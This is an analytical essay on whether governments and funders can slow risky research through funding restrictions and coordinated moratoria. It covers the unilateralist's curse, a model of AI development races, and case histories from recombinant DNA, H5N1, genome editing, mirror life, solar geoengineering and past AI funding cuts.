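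Bostrom and colleagues propose that funders share their evidence before deciding, or leave the decision to a majority vote. Funders can also become more cautious on their own by asking what the project would be worth if everyone else had good reason to decline it. In one version of the model, a lone agent should act when its estimate is above zero. The best threshold rises to 0.54 times the typical error with two agents, and to the full typical error with four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse is not a flaw in collective action for every kind of agent. In practice, a funder would have to know roughly how many others could pay and how reliable they are.

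When several countries could do the research, the one that views the project most favorably is the most likely to allow it, so the problem remains even if every scientist obeys national laws. If countries voted on the project instead, and only those capable of the research took part, a government that had given up that capacity because it judged the work harmful might have no vote.

The argument also applies in reverse, when any one member can block an action. A dominant funder that wrongly judges a valuable field to be dangerous can stop it for everyone. The conditions that let one government succeed alone also make its mistakes more harmful, which is a good reason for it to consult others before refusing funding.

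Critics object that dissenters have often been right. *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action in general. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War though most colleagues with access would probably have objected. They reply that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures. They also accept that if a group is already too timid, the unilateralist's curse may push it closer to the right amount of risk. So in a field with few bold funders, a rule of deferring to the majority could do more harm than good.

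### Races to be first

The unilateralist's curse can arise without competition. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. They say the model also suits other technologies with a large prize for finishing first.

Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, since precautions take effort, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Teams also have a level of enmity toward each other, ranging from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

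The main result is that more teams and more enmity usually increase the danger. If capability also ranges from 0 to 1 and nobody knows how capable any team is, the chance of disaster at an enmity of 1 is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. At an enmity of 0.5, those chances fall to zero and 60 percent. Knowledge of capabilities increases the danger. If each of two teams at an enmity of 1 knows its own capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent.

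When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team. The model doesn't include time, but a higher winning score can stand for an earlier finish. The table gives an example with three teams whose capabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, with enmity set to 1.

| Change | Lead over second place | Chance of disaster | Winning score |
|---|---|---|---|
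| None | 0.2 | 80% | 0.7 |
| Leader's capability falls by 0.1 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.7 |
| Leader withdraws | 0.4 | 60% | 0.3 |
| Second team withdraws | 0.6 | 40% | 0.3 |
| Third team withdraws | 0.2 | 80% | 0.7 |

If the leading team becomes weaker but stays in the race, the pace does not fall, because the team gives up precautions to stay ahead. The pace falls if either of the top two teams leaves, and the danger falls more if the second team leaves than if the leader does. In this example, it makes no difference if a team far behind leaves. A leading country that relies on a funding restriction alone may therefore not slow the race, because private money stays legal and the restriction is more likely to weaken the country's team than to remove it.

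The simplified model has one prize and one decision about safety, while most research fields produce many results that competitors can share. It also leaves out bargaining, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could merge, build trust or agree to move away from the dangerous equilibrium.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers when two rivals would keep such an agreement. Suppose that keeping it is worth 1 to each side, winning the race is worth 1.5, and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0. If racing carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, a country gains by breaking the agreement only if its chance of winning, assuming no catastrophe, is at least 74 percent (1 ÷ (0.9 × 1.5)). Two evenly matched countries would both prefer restraint. But if victory were worth 3, the threshold would fall to 37 percent and both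 might prefer to race. The result therefore depends heavily on how much each government values winning.

### Arguments for acting alone

The most practical argument is that even a modest delay gives people time to prepare. *The Need for Modernization of Biosecurity in the Post-COVID World* reports that during the 2014 pause, NIH supported studies of the risks of gain-of-function research, including the risk of a hypothetical coronavirus leak. The work suggested that strict American precautions made a leak unlikely, but that one could start international outbreaks if communities responded weakly. Opponents can fairly reply that NIH could have paid for such studies without stopping any experiments. The pause was more useful if an experiment might have caused an accident or revealed a dangerous method before the studies were finished.

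A government may also refuse to take part in research because it considers the research wrong, even if refusing does not change world output. This argument does not depend on r or on any coalition. It may be decisive for people who think that we are more responsible for what we do than for what we fail to prevent. Those who judge policies only by their results will find it weak, especially if the stopped work could have saved lives or continues elsewhere under worse conditions.

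A third argument is that some government has to act first. *Antipodal Biosecurity?* concludes that states must regulate risky biology on their own because the World Health Organization lacks the resources and the will to govern it. Hale (2018), in *Catalytic cooperation*, argues that for problems such as climate change, enough early movers can change the incentives for everyone else, so the hard part is starting. The first government to restrict research funding could publish workable definitions and pay for safer methods, which would make its rule easier for others to copy.

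The comparison with climate policy has limits. Clean technology tends to become cheaper as more countries use it, but countries that abstain from valuable research may give up more as rivals leave, because the potential gains for those who remain grow. Also, when the United States stopped reprocessing nuclear fuel, the other main countries doing it continued.

### Arguments against acting alone

In *Dual use and gain-of-function research*, Giordano and DiEuliis (2025) point out that American limits on pathogen research do not bind other countries and may give adversaries an opening. The strength of this objection depends on what the adversary would have done anyway. A government with a secret weapons program needs little encouragement from an American funding rule, and the rule might even deny it published American experiments it could have learned from. But an American withdrawal could help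 it hire scientists or get ahead of American defenses.

A funder that withdraws can also lose oversight. After the H5N1 experiments, an American advisory board reviewed both papers and advised the journals to leave out details of the methods. If the Netherlands had paid for Fouchier's work, American officials might have had less influence over it. The example only partly supports the case for oversight through funding, because the board changed its advice in 2012 and the journals published both papers in full. A government can keep some oversight of research it doesn't fund, as the 2026 pathogen policy does with its reporting requirement, but only at institutions that still want its money for something else.

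The loss of expertise may last longer. Officials need experts in a dangerous technique to recognize it abroad or prepare a defense, and those experts may leave a field that offers no grants. Funding less dangerous related work, such as surveillance and vaccines, would keep many of them, but it would do less to preserve skills that scientists learn only by doing the restricted experiments.

Work may also move to places with laxer rules. Suppose a fraction m of the stopped research moves to laboratories that are k times as likely to have an accident as the original ones. The total risk falls only if m × k is less than 1. If 40 percent of the work moves, the restriction reduces accidents as long as the new laboratories are less than two and a half times as dangerous. If the figure is nearer the 13 percent implied by the study of neglected diseases, the new laboratories would have to be nearly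 eight times as dangerous to cancel the benefit.

The 13 percent may be much too low for pathogen work with military uses. Accident rates at laboratories in different countries are also hard to compare. A government that fears research will move abroad could start by restricting funding for experiments that few foreign laboratories can do, since that work is the least likely to move.

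## What coordinated restraint has achieved

Scientists have several times asked everyone who could do a certain kind of research to refrain from it at the same time, and governments have sometimes joined them. The results range from a worldwide pause that nobody is known to have broken to a proposed agreement that no government has adopted. These efforts relied more on promises and professional opinion than on money, but funders helped sustain some of them.

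| Case | Who agreed | What bound them | How long it held | Who continued | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Nearly all capable laboratories | Professional opinion, then grant conditions | Seven months, then rules that loosened from 1978 | Nobody known during the pause | A real delay, mostly short |
| H5N1 influenza | 40 researchers | Their word | One year | No known signatory | About a year's delay in a small specialty |
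| Heritable genome editing | Scientific societies and many governments | Professional opinion and national laws | Since 2015, with a breach in 2018 | He Jiankui, and laboratories that study embryos | Probably fewer pregnancies, no clear slowing of laboratory work |
| Mirror organisms | 38 scientists and several funders | Public commitments, and a US funding rule since 2026 | Since December 2024 | Nobody known, though work on mirror molecules continues | Too early to tell |
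| Solar geoengineering | No government | Nothing | Not yet in force | Public agencies, foundations and companies | None visible from the proposal |

### The recombinant DNA pause

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, often different species. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer, a biochemist in San Francisco, told a conference in New Hampshire about an enzyme that made the joining much easier. The scientists there voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the dangers, and the Academy turned to Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford.

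In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The letter asked scientists only to weigh carefully a third type, which would link other animal DNA to bacterial DNA, so part of the field could continue.

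No law or contract bound anyone to the pause, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* and Berg's *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004) both describe it as universally observed. Both accounts are favorable to the scientists involved, but there is other evidence that real work stopped. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, pledged to give up experiments of the first type that he had already begun (Fredrickson, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, 1991). Charles Weissmann, who directed a molecular biology institute in Zürich, complained that a small group of colleagues had put experiments of great interest off limits (Cassata and de Chadarevian, *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, 2025).

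The eleven signatories had unusual influence because most molecular biologists worked in the United States. NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and also gave grants to some leading European laboratories. A scientist who ignored the letter would have had to explain this to colleagues who reviewed grant applications and papers. NIH did not order the pause, but its large share of the funding probably discouraged defiance.

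European scientists had mixed feelings. Weissmann reported a suspicion that the Americans already had their first interesting results and were promoting a moratorium that would keep others from catching up. The European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an association of leading scientists, nevertheless supported an international meeting and helped pay for Europeans to attend. Taking part gave them a say in how long the pause lasted and what replaced it.

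Berg had already held back on his own in 1971, when he postponed a plan to put DNA from a monkey tumor virus into gut bacteria after a colleague warned him of the danger. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes how this gave an opportunity to Boyer and Stanley Cohen, another Stanford scientist, who copied recombinant DNA in bacteria in 1973 without using animal viruses. So one laboratory's restraint did not prevent gene cloning, but it may have meant that the first successful experiments used less worrying material.

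### From Asilomar to the NIH guidelines

In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, to decide whether to resume the paused research. About 90 were American, and the rest came from 12 other countries, including the Soviet Union. On the last morning an overwhelming majority agreed to end the pause and proceed with appropriate safeguards. Four or five people opposed the final statement, including Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the 1974 letter.

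The participants had strong reasons to agree on something. Berg points out that they wanted their science to move forward and did not want others to write the rules. On the evening before the vote, lawyers warned them about liability for accidents and suggested that even the secretary of labor might regulate their laboratories. Fredrickson, who later directed NIH, thinks the warnings made the scientists more determined to reach a decision. An activist group, Science for the People, had written to ask them to continue the moratorium until the public had a larger role, but the conference did not formally discuss the letter.

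The day after the conference, an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. In June 1976, NIH issued full guidelines, which assigned each type of experiment one of four levels of physical protection, from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks, protective clothing and showers on exit (P4). The guidelines also required weakened bacteria for many experiments. At the middle of three biological safety levels, only about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory.

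Scientists could now do most of the deferred experiments if they had a suitable laboratory, but the strictest kind was scarce. At the first EMBO committee meeting after Asilomar, members recognized that fears about the research rested more on conjecture than on evidence. Finding out whether the research was dangerous required experiments, so EMBO sponsored tests of bacteria and DNA molecules that carried genetic material from a mouse virus. After two years, the tests showed that none of the recombinant molecules was as infective as the virus's own DNA. A complete ban on the research would have prevented these tests too.

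### How the guidelines spread and loosened

The NIH guidelines at first bound only research that NIH supported. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, describes how other federal agencies then adopted them and most companies followed them voluntarily. Members of Congress proposed measures from licenses to a total moratorium, but Congress passed no law. Some states and local governments adopted their own rules.

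Companies had some ways around the NIH guidelines. Genentech, which Boyer helped to found, avoided them by using genes that chemists had synthesized, as *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes. The government acknowledged in *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* that it had no power to make privately funded laboratories comply, but it offered to process patent applications faster if applicants certified compliance with all or part of the guidelines.

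Countries abroad coordinated mostly by copying another country's rules. In February 1976 the EMBO committee proposed that Western European countries adopt the American guidelines, except for Britain, which was writing its own. The British rules required stricter physical protection but let a national board judge experiments case by case. The committee later left each country to choose between the two systems. The countries never signed a treaty, and the arrangement worked because their scientists wanted compatible rules that would not put them at a disadvantage.

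The same wish not to fall behind later helped loosen the rules. By the end of 1977 a French commission had approved an experiment with DNA from an adenovirus, a common cause of respiratory infections, in a P3 laboratory, while American rules still required P4. A British scientist, representing EMBO at an NIH hearing in December, pointed out that Europeans were already doing studies that Americans could not do because they lacked suitable facilities. In January 1978 American and European virologists met in England and recommended easier rules, most of which NIH adopted that December.

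Johnson reports that in 1981 NIH loosened its rules by exempting research with a laboratory strain of gut bacteria used in about 80 percent of all recombinant DNA studies. By then, scientists had several years of experience and evidence that many of the experiments were safer than they had feared. Both this evidence and competition favored loosening the rules, so the case cannot show how long the rules would have lasted if the danger had turned out to be real.

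The pause is good evidence that coordinated restraint slowed research. If everyone observed it, the deferred experiments came at least seven months later than they could have. For some American work with animal viruses, the delay may have lasted until the end of 1978, more than four years after the letter. The National Library of Medicine concludes that the moratorium slowed progress only briefly, but this is a historical judgment, not a measurement of output against a comparison field. Most molecular biology was free to continue throughout, so the effect on the whole field must have been much smaller than on the deferred experiments.

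Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had since carried out hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without a documented hazard to public health. In hindsight the pause probably prevented little harm, although the scientists could not have known that in 1974. Berg credits the pause with winning public trust and helping to avoid restrictive laws. If he is right, this short delay may have prevented a longer one.

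### The influenza moratorium of 2012

The H5N1 moratorium followed the dispute over Fouchier's and Kawaoka's papers on bird flu. In January 2012 influenza researchers agreed to stop work that could make the virus easier to transmit among mammals. They wanted time to explain the benefits and safety of the research and to let governments review their policies. Science News' *H5N1 influenza research moratorium ends* reports that the researchers originally planned a 60-day pause.

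Scientists who had paused research on modified H5N1 viruses extended the pause to about a year. On 23 January 2013, 40 of them published a letter supporting a return to work in countries that had dealt with the safety questions (CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013)). Fouchier and Kawaoka, who headed the laboratories that had started the dispute, both took part in the pause. The specialty was small enough for 40 people to represent much of it, but no reliable count exists of everyone who could have done the work.

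The signatories made a voluntary pledge with no inspections, but they had little reason to break it. They could study other aspects of influenza for a year, and anyone who secretly continued would have found the results hard to publish. Many also depended on funders who were still deciding what to allow.

Research resumed at different times in different countries. *NIH Statement On Lifting Of The H5N1 Research Moratorium* (2013) explains that American work had to wait because NIH had not finished its new funding rules. Collins and Fauci, who then led NIH and its infectious disease institute, praised the researchers for pausing and giving others time to consider the implications. Although the moratorium had been voluntary, the funder decided when work could resume in the United States.

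The moratorium probably delayed some follow-up experiments by a year, and by somewhat more in laboratories that relied on NIH funding. It could not delay the two original results, because the scientists had finished those experiments before it began. The journals published both papers during the moratorium, so a government worried about what they revealed would have gained little from it. The year was more useful for writing safety rules, but in October 2014, only 21 months after the moratorium ended, the US government still decided that it needed its own funding pause.

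### Heritable human genome editing

Heritable genome editing makes changes to the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos that a child could pass on to later generations. Most proposed moratoria would forbid using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy but would let laboratories continue to study edited embryos. Such moratoria may therefore not slow the research that leads up to that use.

National laws also distinguish between editing embryos in the laboratory and using them to start a pregnancy. By 2020 at least 75 countries prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos, but only about two dozen prohibited laboratory research on them, and 11 expressly permitted it. British law allows licensed laboratories to edit embryos but does not allow clinics to implant them. The United States withholds federal money from the laboratory work.

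In 2015, scientists from the American, British and Chinese academies helped organize an international summit on genome editing. The organizers concluded that laboratory research should proceed with oversight, but nobody should use edited cells to start a pregnancy until there was agreement that doing so was safe and acceptable. Two years later, a report from the US National Academies suggested that heritable editing might one day be permissible for some serious diseases. It did not call for a moratorium, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*.

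In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. His work broke a widely shared professional norm, but there was no signed agreement against it. The summit organizers condemned the work, his university dismissed him, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practicing medicine illegally. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. These responses all came after the births, and the pledge to wait had failed as soon as one capable team rejected it.

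In 2019 a group of scientists proposed a moratorium on the clinical use of heritable human genome editing and an international system of governance. The National Academies responded in their *Statement on Call for Moratorium on and International Governance Framework* (2019). In May 2025 three organizations representing gene therapy scientists and companies asked for a ten-year moratorium (Fierce Biotech, *Gene editing leaders call for 10-year suspension of heritable human genome editing*). Foong's *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2025) traces this call to the events of 2018.

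The three organizations repeated their position that November in response to news about commercial plans (ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025)). They rejected the claim that the technology was ready. Start-ups such as Preventive had raised money to study embryo editing by then, so the organizations' members were no longer the only people with the skill and funds to attempt it.

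Laboratory work also moved forward, with Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University reporting more precise editing of human embryos. *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (Knoepfler, June 2026) then called for a temporary moratorium on heritable use. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, August 2026) argued for waiting at least ten more years. Smith and Hunt see little medical need and worry about unintended changes and about embryos in which the edit reaches only some of the cells.

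It is hard to tell how much the restraint has achieved, because these safety problems would have led most responsible doctors to wait anyway. Laws and He's prison sentence have probably discouraged some doctors from trying to produce edited children. The continued progress with embryos suggests that people have mostly complied with a limit on clinical use but have not agreed to slow the research.

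*Trust in Science* points out that the debate over heritable editing began much as the recombinant DNA debate had, with private discussions, a published call for restraint and then a larger conference. The outcome was less settled. In 2004, Berg had doubted that the Asilomar approach could resolve disputes over changes to the human germline, because these involved commercial interests and deep moral disagreement. Nearly everyone at Asilomar in 1975 wanted the research to resume and disagreed only about precautions. With heritable editing, some people want to prevent clinical use permanently, while others think it would be wrong to withhold it from families with a serious disease.

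### Mirror organisms

Many molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Natural organisms mostly use one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has created, would use the opposite forms, and many immune defenses in people, animals and plants might fail to recognize it.

In December 2024, 38 researchers writing in *Science* called for a halt to efforts to create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that such organisms would not be extremely dangerous (Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024)). They also asked funders to make clear that they would not support such efforts. JCVI's *Risks of mirror bacteria* also recommends oversight of enabling technologies and raw materials, but supports continued work on individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs.

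Some of the scientists who signed the warning had once worked toward mirror life. They do not believe anyone is now actively trying to create a mirror bacterium, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Several American funders have confirmed that they will not pay to create one, or that the synthetic biology they fund should avoid enabling it. In July 2026 the US government went further and included mirror organisms in its ban on funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

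This agreement is early and fairly broad, but most of its members have given up very little. The scientists who dropped their own plans made a real sacrifice, while a funder that promises not to pay for something nobody can yet build has mainly shown that it agrees with the warning. The promise will mean more if the work becomes feasible and someone applies for a grant.

What coordinated restraint on mirror life achieves may depend on progress in research that remains permitted. BBC Science Focus reports that the UN's scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, because laboratories had built several basic parts, including enzymes. Other biologists are trying to build an ordinary cell from scratch, and the same methods might later work with mirror molecules. If, for example, this permitted work takes another 15 years and the final,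 forbidden stage would take two, a group that ignored the agreement after those 15 years would need money and skill only for the last two.

NTI's *Risky Business* proposes that scientists and security experts identify the advances that would bring mirror life too close, and set limits before anyone makes those advances. Earlier limits would give better protection but would also stop more of the useful research. Funders and research overseers could enforce the limits together, since some of the work will have private support.

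Other scientists think the case for stopping is incomplete or premature. The immunologists' association AAI (2025) reports Dr. Perrin's criticism that the original risk report did not examine closely enough how the immune system might respond or which drugs might work against mirror bacteria. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, has argued that a mirror organism is a distant prospect and that fear of it should not hold back research on mirror molecules. Ruslan Medzhitov, an immunologist who coauthored the report, told AAI that an escape could be devastating for the whole world, so everyone needs to agree on how to proceed.

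Both sides want research on mirror molecules to continue. They disagree mainly over how certain the danger must be before anyone sets limits. If Perrin is right that medicine could cope with mirror bacteria, scientists might be giving up a line of research under the agreement for little benefit. But a promise to stop is much easier to obtain before companies, careers and national programs depend on the work.

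### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means reflecting some sunlight away from the earth to cool it, for example by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere. The world spent only about $95 million on this research from 2008 to 2021, or less than $7 million a year, according to the Salata Institute (2024) at Harvard. Governments and philanthropies paid roughly equal amounts. The institute also reported that virtually no outdoor experiments had taken place and that lack of money had impeded research.

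This early restraint owed little to any agreement. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* describes a long-standing taboo that made scientists and funders reluctant to work on the subject. Many feared that a possible technical solution would weaken efforts to cut emissions. Geoengineering is evidence that a field can stay small when most funders avoid it, but each funder decided separately and could reverse its decision.

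In January 2022 a group of academics proposed formalizing the restraint through a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement. The first of its five commitments would stop national agencies from funding development of the technology, at home or through international institutions. The agreement would also oppose outdoor experiments and patents. Its supporters argue that governments should not develop the technology because no international political system could govern it fairly.

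If governments still paid for half of the research and all of them stopped, the approximation used earlier would give a 35 percent fall in output, assuming e = 0.7 and no replacement funding. If foundations and companies replaced 60 percent of the lost money, output would fall by 14 percent. The Salata Institute found that public funders had tended to support more skeptical research, so a ban on public money alone might also leave a field with fewer critics.

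In December 2025 the UN Environment Assembly met without solar geoengineering on its formal agenda. African countries started talks at the meeting with other interested governments about an agreement to ban funding, experiments, patents and official promotion, according to *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (December'2025)*. No government has adopted the agreement. African countries could refuse to host experiments, but they provide little of the world's money for the research, so an agreement among them would have limited direct effect unless it influenced richer governments.

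Meanwhile, other funders have expanded. *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, by the campaign group Geoengineering Monitor, which opposes the technology, reports that public funding grew significantly in 2025, led by £57 million (about $75 million) from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). That equals roughly 11 years of world spending at the earlier average, though ARIA will spread it over several years. The Simons Foundation has started a $50 million fund. The American company Make Sunsets releases balloons and sells customers "cooling credits" for the effect.

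The growth continued in 2026. *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (May'2026)* (Geoengineering News, 2026) lists more ARIA funding, an announcement by the company Stardust about the particles it plans to use, and calls in the US Congress for oversight.

Local opposition has stopped some individual experiments. Harvard scientists canceled a planned balloon test in Sweden in 2021 after objections from Indigenous Saami leaders and environmental groups, and ended the project in 2024. However, Physics Today notes that similar efforts have advanced in less visible settings. Experiments that scientists announce in advance are the easiest to oppose, so opposition may most affect the researchers who are most open about their plans.

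The spending figures show no sign of a slowdown, although public programs might have grown even faster without the non-use proposal. Academics who do not study geoengineering sacrifice almost nothing by signing an open letter, so the number of supporters is a poor measure of how many people have given up research.

### Means other than grants

Journals usually see research after it is finished, whereas funders can refuse money before the work begins. A journal's refusal can deny a scientist credit and keep details from spreading, but it did not matter much to He Jiankui, who announced his results at a conference. Scientists can also post papers online themselves, as Egli's team did with its embryo research. Journals may be more useful for spreading a request to stop. *Science* and *Nature* both printed the 1974 letter, although *Nature* accidentally left out a word, making it seem that the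 signatories wanted to ban a British scientist's long-standing work.

Suppliers of research materials can act earlier and can reach private laboratories. In 1971 Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at NIH, was reluctant to share some hybrid viruses unless the recipients agreed to take precautions. James Watson, who directed one of the laboratories that wanted them, listed ways he could force Lewis to hand them over. Lewis sent samples the next month, but he also persuaded NIH to adopt precautions for sharing such viruses. He could set the first conditions himself because he had a rare material, but he needed NIH's support to maintain them.

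The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria hope that oversight of raw materials could work in a similar way. This seems plausible while few companies make the unusual chemicals in large amounts. It would work less well if laboratories learned to make the chemicals themselves, or if a supplier in another country decided to sell them.

Professional sanctions depend on the offender wanting to remain in the profession. They are a strong threat to a university scientist who needs colleagues, students and a good reputation. They matter less to an investor, or to someone who expects fame to outweigh the disgrace. A scientific society can expel a member or decline to invite someone to speak, but it has no authority over a scientist who never joined.

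National law can carry a prison sentence, which funders and professional societies cannot impose, but it may be unclear what the law forbids. *Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law* describes a dispute over what South African law permits, and argues that debates about governance have often depended on how people interpret or misinterpret legal texts. A scientist looking for a permissive country might choose one where the law is uncertain.

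Laws can also be harder to change than funding conditions. NIH could relax its recombinant DNA guidelines within a few years, as evidence of safety accumulated, because Congress had not written them into law. That flexibility helped because the danger turned out to be small. If the danger had been real, the same flexibility would have made it easier for scientists who wanted to compete with Europe to weaken the rules too soon.

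## Artificial intelligence research

Governments have twice sharply cut funding for artificial intelligence (AI) research, in the United States after 1966 and in Britain after 1973. In both cases officials acted because advisers thought the research was failing, not because anyone feared it would succeed. Governments were the main funders then, but companies pay for most AI research now, so a similar cut would affect much less of the field.

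### Machine translation after 1966

During the Cold War, American agencies paid for research on translating Russian scientific texts by computer. The early systems worked poorly, and in 1964 the agencies set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to judge the field's progress. The committee concluded in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and twice as expensive as human translation, and that nobody could predict when it would become useful. ALPAC (1966) instead supported work on improving human translation, with machines as aids.

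The agencies had spent roughly $20 million on machine translation over about ten years, or about $2 million a year. The yearly loss was probably no more than that, because some projects kept their money. Hutchins writes in *ALPAC* (1996) that the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years, but in *Machine Translation*, another history, puts the gap at about a decade. The difference may depend on how much money counts as a return of funding. New approaches revived the field in the 1980s, but the Defense Department's research agency did not begin its main machine translation program until the early 1990s.

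Some machine translation work continued in the United States. A group at the University of Texas kept its Air Force support into the 1970s. The Air Force also kept using machine translation. In 1970 it replaced its old system with Systran, whose developer, Peter Toma, had worked on an earlier government project at Georgetown University. Many other researchers moved into the general study of language by computer, which ALPAC had favored. In 1968 their professional association dropped "machine translation" from its name.

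Other governments mostly carried on as before, and research continued in Canada, France, West Germany and the Soviet Union. By 1977 a Montreal team had a system that translated weather forecasts from English into French. Canada had its own reason to pay for this, since its government works in both languages. Khlyustova writes in *From the Magnetic Drum to the Babylonian Fish* that the pessimism after ALPAC mainly affected the United States.

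It is hard to say how much of the collapse ALPAC caused. The Georgetown project, one of the largest in the country, had already lost its funding in 1963, and the agencies that asked for the review were probably already unhappy with the results. But the report probably made the decline steeper and longer. Hutchins recalls that for years afterwards researchers kept quiet about any interest in machine translation. A company or foundation that might have replaced the federal money would have heard the same low opinion of the field, so replacement (r) was probably close to zero.

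### British research after 1973

In the early 1970s Brian Flowers, head of Britain's Science Research Council, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI research. The American AI pioneer John McCarthy explains in his critical *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the council was the main funder of science in British universities and needed to decide on requests for AI grants. In his report, *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill says he is giving a lay person's view after two months of reading and discussion.

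Lighthill approved of research on factory automation and using computers to study the brain, but was much more dismissive of research into AI for its own sake, according to the Royal Society's *brain boxes* (2025). Funding for that kind of work became harder to get after the council published his report in 1973, though it is uncertain how much money British AI lost. The cuts hit Edinburgh hardest, then the country's leading center for AI, but research continued there on a smaller scale, and at other universities such as Sussex and Essex.

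Some of the best-known scientists left Edinburgh in these years, but not all of them left Britain or the field. Harry Barrow, who had worked on the university's robot, went to California. Christopher Longuet-Higgins moved to Sussex and Robert Kowalski to Imperial College London. Quarrels within the Edinburgh group had begun before the report and probably contributed to some of the departures.

American defense officials also cut some AI research in the mid-1970s, but they had reasons apart from Britain's example. Congress had told the Defense Department in 1969 to fund only research with a direct military use, and some of the department's own projects had disappointed officials. Lighthill's report may have strengthened the case for the cuts without being necessary to it.

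Public money returned to British AI on a large scale in 1983 with the Alvey program, worth about £350 million over five years. The government supplied about £200 million and industry the rest. The program covered chips and software as well as AI. Britain started it largely to keep up with Japan, which had announced an ambitious computing project. The Japanese project drew on a style of programming that Kowalski had helped to develop at Edinburgh, so the research that survived the cuts indirectly helped to bring the funding back.

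*What is science for?* (2020), by the historian Jon Agar, notes that people have often treated Lighthill's criticisms as a major cause of the slowdown in AI. But Agar found that the council had strongly indicated to Lighthill what it expected, and the Royal Society adds that the council was already worried about costs. If so, the council might have cut AI spending even without the report, or after commissioning a similar one from someone else. KubeDojo's *The Lighthill Devastation*, an online history of AI, also calls the popular story that Lighthill alone caused Britain's "AI winter" too blunt.

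Both episodes are imperfect evidence about the effects of a funding restriction. ALPAC and Lighthill advised funders that some research was a poor use of money, which gave other funders a reason not to support it either. If a government refused to fund AI because it might become too powerful, investors would get nearly the opposite impression and might spend more.

### Public and company spending now

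Some figures for AI spending include R&D, while others include the buildings and chips that companies buy, whether for research or for serving customers.

| Spending | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| American companies' AI R&D, 2023 | $65 billion | Research and product development in all industries |
| Federal money for computer and information sciences, fiscal year 2024 | About $11 billion | All computing research, including much that is not AI |
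| NSF support for AI, mid-2020s | More than $700 million a year | Mostly university research and training |
| Capital investment by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, 2025 | Roughly $400 billion | Data centers, chips and other long-lived assets, much of it for AI |

Adding these rows together would count some money twice. If a company buys $10 billion of chips and writes off the cost over five years, part of that $2 billion a year may also appear in its R&D spending. The $400 billion roughly shows how much computing power companies can buy, but it does not measure research spending. The $65 billion also includes a lot of ordinary product development, and company spending has grown quickly since 2023.

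The government also pays AI companies as a customer. In 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A ban on research grants would not stop these purchases.

### What a ban on federal grants could change

The table applies the earlier approximation, with r at zero and e at 0.7, to a hypothetical case in which the US government stops all grants for research on advanced AI. It leaves out all foreign spending and uses company spending from 2023, and both choices overstate the effect.

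| Case | s | b | Fall in output | Delay to a result ten years away | Delay to a result two years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All $11 billion of federal computing research counts as advanced AI | 14% | 1 | 10% | 14 months | 12 weeks |
| Federal AI research is $3 billion, and the ban stops half | 4% | 0.5 | 1.5% | 2 months | 11 days |
| Training the leading companies' models | Near 0 | 1 | Near 0 | Almost none | Almost none |

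The first case deliberately exaggerates by treating research on databases and computer security as advanced AI. The second uses a hypothetical but more reasonable sum. In the third, the companies pay for the training runs themselves, so a grant ban would withdraw almost nothing.

The value of 0.7 is also a guess for AI, because most of the evidence on e comes from biomedical laboratories. AI research needs expensive computing as well as staff, so a small grant may still produce a useful idea but cannot pay for a large training run.

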